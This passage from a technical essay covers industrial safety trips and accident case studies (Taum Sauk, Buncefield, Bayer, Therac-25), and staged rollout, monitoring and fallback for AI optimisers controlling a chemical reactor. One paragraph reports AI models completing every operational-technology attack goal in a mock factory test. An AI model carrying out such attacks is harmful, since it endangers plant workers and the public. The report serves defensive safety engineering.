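The original heights had caused trouble because the lower probe sat exactly at the level where the last pump normally stopped. Two weeks after the reservoir went back into service, that probe stopped a pump. The next day a consultant changed the program so that the pumps would stop only if a probe stayed wet for one minute, and wrote that he was there to have the probes raised. Nobody could later explain the choice of height. In February 2005 he also changed the program so that both probes had to be wet before the pumps would stop. He told FERC that he may have done this to match a similar change to the probes that detect low water. FERC found no record of the technical reasons for either program change.

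The height of the probes mattered most on the night of the accident. With the probes at their original heights, even the altered program would have stopped the pumps with the water about 22 cm below the wall's lowest point. With the probes at their final heights, restoring the original program and shortening the delay to ten seconds would have stopped the pumps at a water level about 9 cm lower, by FERC's estimate, but the water would still have been 12 cm over the wall.

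On 25 September, winds from the remains of Hurricane Rita had already driven waves over the wall while the water stood 12 cm below the wall's lowest point. The waves cut gullies up to 30 cm deep. Neither probe gave a signal, although both would have been under water at their original heights. AmerenUE repaired the gullies with gravel. Five days later, staff found the probes above the wall's lowest point, and the probes stayed there until the dam failed. According to Water Power Magazine, the Missouri utility regulator's staff concluded that the breach was "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that its sensors were unreliable.

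### Reducing false trips safely

AmerenUE's false trips were a real problem, but it had better ways to fix them. Stopping the last pump 30 cm lower would have restored the old margin and kept the water well below the probes during normal operation, though it would have reduced capacity by about 1.3%. A ten-second delay would also have screened out most waves, since FERC doubts that a wave would keep a probe wet for more than a few seconds.

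A third probe would have helped too. Suppose each probe has a one-in-100 chance of missing high water, independently of the others. If either of two probes can stop the pumps, the protection fails only when both miss it, about one time in 10,000. If both must detect it to stop the pumps, one miss defeats the protection, which happens about one time in 50. If any two of three probes can stop the pumps, the protection fails about one time in 3,400, and one faulty probe still can't cause a false trip. Plants often use this arrangement, called two-out-of-three voting.

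For the example reactor, the equivalent mistake would be to raise the trip from 200 °C to 208 °C because an optimiser running at 194 °C kept setting it off. The trip would still pass every test of its electronics, but it could no longer keep the vessel below 220 °C, because the highest workable setting is 206 °C. An engineer who proposes a higher trip setting should first consider lowering the optimiser's target, and should have to recalculate the highest workable setting.

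### Comparing instruments

Three sensors in one pipe gave AmerenUE less protection than they appeared to, because the software could not detect an error that all of them shared. It could detect one sensor that disagreed with the other two, and AmerenUE dropped one from the average for that reason.

Other information in the control room would have revealed the error. With both pumps running, the reservoir normally rose 30 cm in eight minutes or less. On 11 December the displayed level rose only 5 cm in 20 minutes instead of about 90 cm. Late on 13 December it dropped 46 cm in one minute while the pumps were filling the reservoir. The control system recorded how fast the level changed, but FERC found no alarm for physically implausible rates.

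AmerenUE also had a pressure sensor in the penstock, the large pipe that carries water down to the turbines. Charts made after the accident show the gap between this sensor's readings and those of the other sensors widening on 2 December and again on 13 December. An alarm with a fixed threshold might not have worked well, because the gap also varied with water temperature through the year. A sudden jump would have been easier to detect.

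Each of the reactor's two temperature sensors is allowed an error of up to 2 °C, so if their readings differ by more than 4 °C, at least one is outside its allowance. Until a technician knows which one, the control system should switch off the optimiser and return the reactor to 185 °C. Correcting the display and carrying on, as AmerenUE did, is reasonable for a sensor with a steady error, but not for one that has come loose and may move again.

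### Buncefield

Three days before the Taum Sauk breach, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official British account, Tank 912 had a gauge that staff used to monitor filling and an independent high-level switch that should have stopped it. IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire, report finds* reports that the switch was above the alarm levels and should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded its own alarm.

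On the night of 10 December 2005 the gauge stuck, so the display stayed level while the tank went on filling. The ordinary alarms relied on the same gauge, so they did not sound. The switch also failed to act. Just before 6 am, petrol began to spill from the vents in the tank's roof. It formed a cloud of vapour that exploded, and the fire burned for five days.

The gauge had been unreliable since a service in August. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, counts 14 faults in three months, or about one a week. TWinFM reports that neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors responded effectively. Each fault during a fill could leave the tank relying on the switch, its last protection. If only one fault in 50 did so, this would happen about once a year.

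The switch failed because a padlock was missing. According to HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, technicians test this kind of switch by raising a lever or plate on its head to simulate a high level. Afterwards, a padlock has to hold the lever in its working position, because otherwise the lever can drop to a position in which the switch no longer responds to a full tank. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) notes that the supplier did not pass this information on. Elliott traces the order for the switch from the depot's engineers through a company that assembled the trip system to the manufacturer, so instructions had to travel back through the same chain.

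The test could not reveal the fault because the switch would work whenever a technician raised the lever, and could become useless again once the technician let go. British courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

### Proof tests

A proof test is a planned check for hidden faults in a trip. More frequent tests shorten the time faults can stay hidden, but they do not help with faults that the tests themselves cause. If technicians leave the reactor's trip disabled after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, the trip is disabled 1% of the time in addition to its ordinary faults. With yearly tests, it then fails about once in 53 demands instead of once in 114. Monthly tests improve this only to about once in 93, and no test schedule can do better than once in 100.

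Tests also miss faults in the parts they don't cover. At Taum Sauk in February 2005, contractors checked the upper probe's alarm by lowering the probes into the water. This showed that the probe could detect water, but not that rising water would reach it before the top of the wall. Plants have a strong incentive not to test the final valve, because closing it stops production. If half of the reactor trip's dangerous faults were in the feed valve, and technicians tested only the sensor and logic each year, the trip's average chance of failure after ten years would be about one in 21.

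A full test of the reactor's trip might go like this:

1. The technicians record the trip's condition before they clean, adjust or move anything. If they work the feed valve a few times first, they may free a valve that would have stuck in an emergency.
2. They take the trip's sensor out of its metal pocket and warm it in a heated bath, with a calibrated thermometer beside it, until the trip acts. This checks the sensor and the 200 °C setting together.
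3. They check that the feed valve closes fully and time it from the moment the bath reaches 200 °C. The safety calculation allows one minute for the whole response, so a valve that takes 90 seconds has failed even though it closes.
4. They put the sensor back, making sure it touches the bottom of the pocket, since an air gap would slow its response. They then reset the trip and remove any bypass.
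5. A second person checks the sensor, the valve and every lever, lock and switch against a list.

The second person's check is the one that would have mattered at Buncefield, provided the checklist included the padlock. The checklist should come from the manufacturer's instructions, and technicians need to know what each item is for. A technician who thinks a padlock only deters tampering may reasonably decide that a fenced site doesn't need it.

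The test record should give the initial result as well as the final one. If technicians find the valve stuck, repair it and write only "passed", engineers will underestimate its failure rate and may extend the time between tests. A real trip can count as a test of the parts it used, as long as someone checks how fast they responded.

### Bayer CropScience

A working protection can also fail because someone has switched it off. On 28 August 2008, a tank exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers and injuring eight others. The plant was restarting the unit that made methomyl, an insecticide, after upgrading its control system. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, documented the case in *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion* (2011).

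The tank destroyed leftover methomyl by breaking it down in hot solvent. An interlock kept the leftover material out until the tank held clean solvent at a minimum temperature, because methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. In hot solvent it breaks down about as fast as it arrives, but in a cold tank it can build up and then react all at once. Staff deliberately overrode the interlock and fed the material in too early. The reaction ran away, and the pressure burst the tank. Solvent sprayed out and caught fire immediately.

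The CSB treated the override as a principal cause, but other things also went wrong during the start-up. The control board was not properly configured for the new system, the operators had too little training on it, and nobody had reviewed and approved the operating procedure. Staff discovered partway through that some essential instruments were missing. A monitor for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used in the unit, was out of service, but the plant's emergency staff assumed it worked. Like the vibration monitoring at Sayano-Shushenskaya, it was in place but unusable.

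Installing an optimiser creates similar conditions. The screens are new, the operators are still learning, and interlocks may trip on harmless readings that used to be routine. Staff may then be tempted to bypass an interlock to keep the project on schedule. CSB recommended that Bayer make its procedures cover every operating mode, including start-up and temporary operation. For an optimiser, that would mean a tested procedure for switching it on, switching it off and running with part of the equipment out of service. It would also mean allowing no bypasses during the first weeks except for a planned test.

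### Bypasses that end

Plants cannot ban bypasses, because technicians sometimes have to repair a trip's sensor while the process runs. But a bypassed trip fails whenever it is needed, so the share of the year it spends bypassed adds almost directly to its chance of failure. The table starts from the reactor's trip, which is tested yearly.

| Time bypassed in a year | Chance that the trip fails when needed | Fails about once in |
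|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 114 demands |
| 8 hours | 1.0% | 103 demands |
| 3 days | 1.7% | 59 demands |
| 30 days | 9.0% | 11 demands |

About 11 hours of bypass a year is enough to push this trip out of the SIL 2 range. A single bypass forgotten for a month adds about as much unprotected time as nine years of ordinary hidden faults.

The table also assumes that emergencies are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which the Bayer explosion contradicts. If all three days of bypass fell during start-ups, and demands were ten times as frequent then, the trip would fail about once in 12 demands instead of once in 59.

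A good bypass system makes each bypass visible and temporary. When a technician needs to replace the reactor's trip sensor, the shift supervisor hands over a key that disables that sensor's input and leaves the manual stop button working. A log records who asked, why, when the bypass started and when it must end. A message stays on the operators' screens until the bypass ends, and the next shift has to acknowledge it. After eight hours the supervisor has to end the bypass or get a more senior manager to renew it. An alarm an hour before the deadline is more useful than ending the bypass automatically, which would stop the plant if the new sensor were not yet connected.

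IEC 61511 also expects a plant that keeps running to make up for the lost protection. On the reactor, someone could watch the temperature full time within reach of the stop button. The temperature can rise another 12 °C at worst after the feed is closed, so that person has to act before 208 °C. They would have 5.75 minutes if the cooling failed at 185 °C, but only 3.75 minutes if it failed at 193 °C. The optimiser should therefore be off whenever the trip is bypassed, and an interlock can enforce this by preventing it from starting. The watcher also depends on the control system's sensor while the trip's own is out, so the plant should run the reactor cooler than 185 °C and finish the repair quickly.

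Managers should review the total hours that trips spend bypassed each month. If technicians keep bypassing a trip for the same reason, the plant should fix the cause, perhaps by adding a second sensor that can take over during repairs. No AI agent should be able to operate a bypass, and a simple way to ensure this is to require a physical key that stays in a supervisor's office.

### Software in place of hardware

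Some designers have removed independent protection on purpose. The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine whose software took over safety functions that hardware interlocks had performed in earlier models. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis left out the software, although almost all responsibility for safety rested on it, and early investigations assumed that the hardware was at fault. The manufacturer later added a hardware circuit, among other fixes, that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner note that this protected against a wide range of software errors as well as hardware failures.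 Three decades later, Leveson's *The Therac-25* warned that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A plant that moved its 200 °C trip into the same program as its optimiser would repeat the original mistake.

### Attacks on safety systems

Most modern trips run on programmable controllers, so someone who can reach the controller over a network may be able to change the trip. In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram its controllers. They made a mistake, and the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. Investigators then found the intrusion. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block program changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

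Such attacks have needed rare skills. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) considered industrial systems hard targets because of their distinct structures and proprietary protocols, but expected that machine learning could change this. In October 2026, AI models met all eight attack goals that the US contractor Booz Allen set them in a mock factory, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). The models paused for human approval before any physical action, but a local setting still blocked one attempt to start a motor remotely.

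Physical write protection is the most direct defence, because software cannot turn a key. The key switch on the trip's controller should stay in the position that blocks changes, with the key locked away and an alarm if the switch moves. The control system can still receive the trip's measurements through a one-way link. Engineers should connect the computer that programs the trip only when they need it, and afterwards compare the controller's program with an approved copy. A very simple trip, such as a temperature switch and relay that close the reactor's feed, has no program to alter and no network connection, and the same is true of a spring-operated relief valve.

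A key does not stop an authorised person from making a bad change. The consultant at Taum Sauk had permission to edit the program, and FERC found no formal process for controlling such changes. Whoever made a change also decided how much to test it. One faulty edit left two letters out of a signal's name, so one of the two pumps would never have responded to the probes. That pump had already stopped for the night, and AmerenUE found the mistake only after the dam had failed. A second engineer should review each change against the original safety calculation, and the plant should then repeat the full proof test, including every pump or valve the trip is meant to stop.

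## Moving from simulation to unattended control

Even with sound limits, a safety filter and a tested trip, a plant's operators still have to decide how much its optimiser may do unattended. The best-documented projects widened that authority in stages, because each stage tests something the previous one cannot. The table shows how this might work on the example reactor, where the optimiser will eventually move the temperature setpoint by itself.

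| Stage | What the optimiser does | What it must show to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs a simulated reactor | Stays below 195 °C in every fault it should survive, and hands over correctly in the rest | Results that collapse when engineers change the simulated heating or cooling |
| Shadow running | Reads live data and calculates commands that nobody carries out | Predictions that match the plant, and commands that engineers can explain | Commands that the filter would have blocked |
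| Advice | Recommends setpoints that operators enter | Few rejections, each with a known cause | Repeated rejections for the same reason |
| Supervised control | Moves the setpoint up to 187 °C while an operator watches | No unexplained takeovers, in hot and cold weather and with several batches of catalyst | Any demand on the trip, or a steady rise in filter corrections |
| Unattended control | Moves the setpoint up to 190 °C at any hour | The same record, for as long as it runs | Any of the warning signs described below |

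Shadow running shows whether a command looks sensible, but not what it would have done, because the reactor is responding to the operators' commands. The advice stage shows the effects of the recommendations that operators accept. However, operators reject the worst advice, so the temperature record looks better than the optimiser alone would have made it. If operators reject one recommendation in 200 and the optimiser makes 24 a day, then about every eight days an optimiser acting alone would carry out a command that an experienced person would have refused. Engineers should therefore explain every rejection before they let the optimiser act alone.

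It is better to end a stage once the optimiser has encountered a listed set of conditions than after a fixed period, because three quiet months might include no hot weather, new catalyst or pump failure. A plant can also allow unattended control in steady running and forbid it during start-up. A retrained policy should be treated as new and go back at least as far as shadow running.

### The ENEOS Materials column

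ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of rubber, by separating it from a substance with a similar boiling point. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. PID loops and predictive control had not achieved both goals, partly because rain and snow suddenly changed the air temperature.

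The company chose the column for that reason. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department, told a conference that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well, according to a Control Global article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa. The choice also let people follow each change and enter it by hand, because the valves needed adjusting only every 15 minutes. That would be impossible with an optimiser that moves a valve every ten seconds.

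The project began in August 2020, when the column still belonged to the chemical company JSR. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the AI on it by reinforcement learning. They then ran the trained model on past operating data to check whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. On live data, they also checked product quality and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the model's instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further.

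For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they could have reviewed about 17,500 recommendations. The companies' accounts do not give the number rejected, which would be the most useful result of this stage.

The AI then took direct control of the valves, but according to Sakura it "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to ordinary control. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

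From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators with that worry should be able to switch the AI off before they call.

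A run of 35 days is also too short to show that failures are rare. Even with no failures, the rate could be as high as 31 a year, at 95% confidence. After a maintenance shutdown, the AI ran the column for most of another year, in which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and the companies formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model. Four years without a failure still allows a rate of up to 0.75 a year at the same confidence level, well above the one failure in ten years that engineers usually assume for an ordinary control loop.

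The accounts also differ on whether the same model was in use throughout those years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, but the company's later customer story says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If so, the 35-day run is evidence about the earlier version. The staff were building another version to hold the level within 2% of its target instead of 5%, and sensibly planned to return to the current one if it did not work.

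The best-known figure is a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving may be a smaller share of the column's total steam use. All the figures come from the companies that built and run the system.

### Newer deployments

Yokogawa followed a similar path at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), engineers trained the controllers in a simulator, evaluated them, and then extended their control over the gas-treatment unit in three phases. The article reports a significant decrease in manual intervention, a more modest result than the claim of no takeovers at Yokkaichi.

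AI control is also becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announces a version of its CENTUM control system that includes AI functions as standard and has been on sale since 19 November 2026. A plant may therefore be able to get from a software upgrade what took ENEOS Materials an 18-month project, and could easily skip the stages that made that project convincing.

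Honeywell's (2026) Experion Cognition platform goes further by detecting abnormal situations and acting on the operator's behalf. The petrochemical company Borouge International demonstrated it live at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. Abnormal situations are harder to handle than steady running because they are rare in the training data. The announcement does not include a count of wrong or unnecessary actions. By contrast, Evonik and Imubit (2026) started a pilot in Singapore in which the AI only informs operators and engineers. They are also setting performance baselines during the pilot to measure any later savings against.

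An independent trial had a less encouraging result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The controller ran a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that make both heat and electricity. The table compares it with the factory's usual control rules.

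| | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real plant, 3 days: rules | Real plant, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature | 1.1 °C | 0.9 °C | 1.1 °C | 3.5 °C |

An 18% saving in simulation became a 4% loss on the real plant. The test lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, but the temperature shortfall more than tripled. An earlier warning sign was that several simulator parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed range when the engineers fitted them to measurements, which suggests that the fitted values were compensating for something the simulator left out. If this happens with the reactor's simulator, the team should revise it before training a policy on it.

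If the heat store's temperature left a set range, the factory's control hardware restored the old rules, then let the learned controller resume as soon as the temperature returned to the range. Resuming automatically is reasonable on a research heating network, but on the reactor a person should find the cause first, for the same reason that a trip should not reset itself.

### Faults on purpose

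The faults that matter most seldom occur in normal operation, so engineers have to create them before release. The best way to do this is to connect the plant's real control hardware to a simulated reactor whose heating, cooling and delays differ from those in training. Each test needs a pass mark set beforehand.

Sensor faults come first because they can mislead both the optimiser and the filter. Suppose engineers make the simulated control sensor drift slowly downwards. The control system should switch off the optimiser when this sensor and the trip's sensor differ by more than 4 °C. By then, a reactor with a target of 190 °C would really be at about 194 °C, still within its limit, but with a target of 193 °C it would be at about 197 °C, over the limit, and the test would fail. The agents in the RISE timber-dryer trial missed a drifting humidity sensor, so they would have failed a test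 of this kind before reaching a real dryer.

Engineers test for lost cooling by stopping the simulated pump for two minutes at the worst-case heating rate. The reactor should start at 190 °C, peak at 198 °C and recover without a trip. They then repeat the test but leave the pump off. The trip should act after two and a half minutes, and the temperature should peak at about 212 °C. The optimiser must not try to reopen the feed afterwards, and must not resume control until a person allows it.

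Stale data are easy to overlook. In the earlier example of a crashed computer, the cooling stayed at 30% and the reactor warmed from 190 °C to its trip in just over eight minutes. A data link that keeps delivering the same reading could have the same effect, and the watchdog would not detect the fault because the optimiser would still be calculating. A check that waits ten minutes before reporting an unchanging reading would act too late. A three-minute wait would catch the fault at 193.6 °C. Rejecting any reading whose timestamp is too old would also catch it.

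Engineers should also crash the optimiser's computer, cut its network connection and force a handover while the temperature is rising. The same test programme should include checks on the model itself, like the unit tests in the chiller trials.

### Searching for the edge of safe behaviour

Testing the optimiser against a list of faults shows whether it passes each test, but not how close it came to failing. For one fault, engineers can find the point of failure by repeatedly halving the interval between a pass and a failure. They might stop the simulated pump for four minutes, which causes a trip, then for two, which does not, then for three, and so on. Six runs locate the shortest stoppage that causes a trip to within eight seconds, whereas evenly spaced tests would need 32 runs for the same precision.

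With the reactor at 190 °C, the edge is at two and a half minutes. If the control sensor also reads 2 °C low, the reactor is really at 192 °C and the edge moves to two minutes, exactly the time the standby pump needs. The two faults together therefore leave no margin, although either alone leaves some.

Halving does not work well when several conditions vary at once. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a method for that case. It takes a finished policy and recommends whether to release it, in three steps:

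1. **Search.** A program simulates the policy under different combinations of sensor noise, delay and drift. It fits a statistical model to the results and chooses each new combination where that model predicts a score near the pass mark, where the prediction is uncertain, and where the plant is likely to operate.
2. **Estimate.** A neural network converts the results into an estimated risk that the policy is unsafe. The program compares such estimates with the known results of 500 other policies, and adds a margin large enough to cover the underestimates in 90% of cases.
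3. **Decide.** If the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, the policy can go into service. If the estimate alone is above 5%, the answer is no. In between, the program abstains and a conventional controller keeps running the plant.

With a margin of two percentage points, for example, the program would pass a policy with an estimated risk of 1%, abstain on one at 4%, and fail one at 8%.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant. Of the policies it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival in the main comparison. It reached a definite answer for 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. Removing the option to abstain raised the error rate to 16.4%. The method's advantage was smaller against an older boundary-search method that the main comparison left out. With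 every method adjusted to decide 85% of cases, the error rate was 4.8% for the new method and 7.2% for the older one. The new method also needed fewer simulated runs, 152 against 185.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It caps the share of all candidate policies that are both approved and unsafe at 10%, so if the program approved half the candidates, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate resembles the 500 comparison policies. A plant that trains 50 policies and submits only the best-scoring one breaks that assumption, for much the same reason that a search favours a model's errors.

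The definition of "unsafe" is too lenient for a hard limit. A policy counts as unsafe only if it fails in more than 5% of the simulated scenarios, where a scenario fails if this score is below 0.8:

score = 1 − (0.5*v* + 0.3*c* + 0.2*r*)

Here *v* is the rate of violations, *c* measures the worst outcomes and *r* is the share of the run spent recovering. A policy that breaks a limit 10% of the time loses only 0.05 from its score through *v*, so it can still pass if the other terms are small. On the reactor, engineers should replace the score with a rule that any run above 195 °C fails.

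Approvals also become less reliable when conditions change. The share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2% when conditions differed by 10% from those the method assumed, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Recalibrating with recent data lowered the latter figure to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and recommend shadow running as well. The method therefore fits best between the simulation and shadow stages, where a wrong approval wastes time but hurts nobody.

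### What to watch after release

Once the optimiser is running unattended, the earliest warning is a rise in the number of commands the filter corrects. If the filter normally corrects ten commands a week and corrections occur independently, a week with 20 or more would happen by chance only about once in five and a half years, so 20 is a reasonable threshold for returning to supervised control. But corrections tend to come in clusters, so the plant should set the real threshold from its own records.

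A process can move closer to its limit while every reading is still within the allowed range, so the plant should also track how long it would take to trip if cooling stopped now. If that time stays below two minutes, the standby pump can no longer prevent a trip, and the optimiser's target should come down.

Any demand on the trip should switch off the optimiser until someone has found the cause. Even a few demands can invalidate the assumptions behind the trip's design, as the calculation for one demand in ten years showed.

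Drift appears as a growing gap between predicted and measured temperatures. If the hourly errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the daily average should be within about 0.6 °C of zero on 95% of days. A daily average error of 1 °C that persists for several days is a reason to return the system to advisory mode and check the model. The 60% limit on the cooling valve catches drift in the plant itself.

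Operators' skills can decay without affecting any of these numbers. At Yokkaichi, people once made about 96 rounds of valve adjustments a day. The AI now makes them, so operators hired since 2022 may never have adjusted the valves themselves. The remedy is practice, such as one shift a month with the optimiser off and a timed exercise in which a simulated fault forces a handover. If too few operators pass, the plant should stop running the optimiser unattended until they do.

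The optimiser should lose authority automatically under conditions such as missing or stale data, sensors that disagree by more than 4 °C, a temperature above 195 °C, or a bypass on the trip. The fallback controller then takes the reactor back to 185 °C. Operators should also be free to switch the optimiser off at any time without giving a reason, because having to justify it will make them hesitate.

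### The agencies' guidance

In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC, and allied agencies issued similar guidance. They advise owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI, which is how ENEOS Materials chose its column. They also recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in the working plant.

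Where AI changes control logic directly, the agencies recommend human intervention points, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state. On the reactor, the optimiser might need a person's approval to go above 188 °C, to continue when the two temperature sensors differ by 2 °C, or to move from start-up to normal running. Owners should also set minimum levels for the AI's safety and performance, and revert to non-AI control if either falls below its minimum. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's.

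The agencies say language models should not make safety decisions because they can produce plausible but false information, as Joo and Kim's agents did. This does not rule out using them as planners whose proposals are checked against fixed rules.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no numbers, so a plant could follow it with thresholds too loose to be useful. It does at least give an inspector or insurer grounds to ask for the list of thresholds and the record of each time one of them switched off the AI.

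### Can an operator step in soon enough?

Much of this advice relies on people, and critics object that people cannot act in time. The critics are right about sudden faults on the reactor. If the cooling fails at 190 °C, the operator has at most two and a half minutes before the trip. Some processes move too fast for a person to respond. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a learned controller that, in simulation, brought the plasma in a fusion device back into position in 10 to 19 milliseconds. The agencies also warn that with active AI control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

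Better prediction might give operators more time to respond. Honeywell reports that in several pilots its platform made predictions 5 to 10 minutes, on average, before an alarm. That would help with slow faults such as a fouled jacket, but not with a pump that stops without warning, and the extra time is well short of the 20 to 30 minutes recommended for a safety alarm. Honeywell also promotes the platform as a way to give operators more responsibilities and to let less experienced ones match veterans. Both would save money, but they could leave the plant with busier and less practised operators when the AI fails.

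The objection is weaker for slow processes. Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025) describes RL Core, a Canadian company that uses reinforcement learning in water treatment and agrees hard limits with a plant's operators before the AI goes live. Revan MacQueen, an engineer at RL Core, says the operators are always in control. That can be true where conditions change over hours, and it probably was at Yokkaichi, where the valves had needed attention only every 15 minutes.

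A plant should rely on an operator only for faults where it has timed the whole response, and leave the rest to the automatic trip. People are better used for decisions that take hours or weeks, such as lowering a target, rejecting a retrained model or returning the optimiser to an earlier stage. Adding a person to watch the optimiser does not make a plant ready for unattended control if the plant has no automatic protection fast enough for its sudden faults.

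### Judging the work

An inspector, insurer or plant manager can test the main claims without understanding the optimiser's code.

| Claim | Evidence wanted | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are right | A calculation from the damage point down to the target, with measured response times | Limits copied from alarm settings or past habits |
| The optimiser stays within them | The number of test runs with any violation, and the highest temperature reached | Only averages, or only tests without faults |
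| The simulator is accurate | A comparison with plant data from conditions outside the training set | Fitted parameters at the edge of their range |
| The filter catches bad commands | Tests with a wrong heating rate, delays and frozen readings | The same simulator used to design and test it |
| The trip is independent | A site inspection of its sensor, logic, valve and network connections | A shared sensor, or a network link that can change its settings |
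| The trip is reliable enough | Full tests that include the valve, and a demand rate measured since the optimiser started | A demand rate from before the optimiser |
| The optimiser has a long safe record | Hours in control for the current version, with every takeover and trip explained | "No model-related problems", with no definition |
| Operators can take over | Timed exercises with the optimiser off | A promise that they can intervene at any time |
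| It saves energy | A baseline set in advance, for similar weather and output | A percentage with no clear starting amount |
| The plant will switch it off when necessary | Written thresholds and a log of each time they acted | Operators who have to ask permission |
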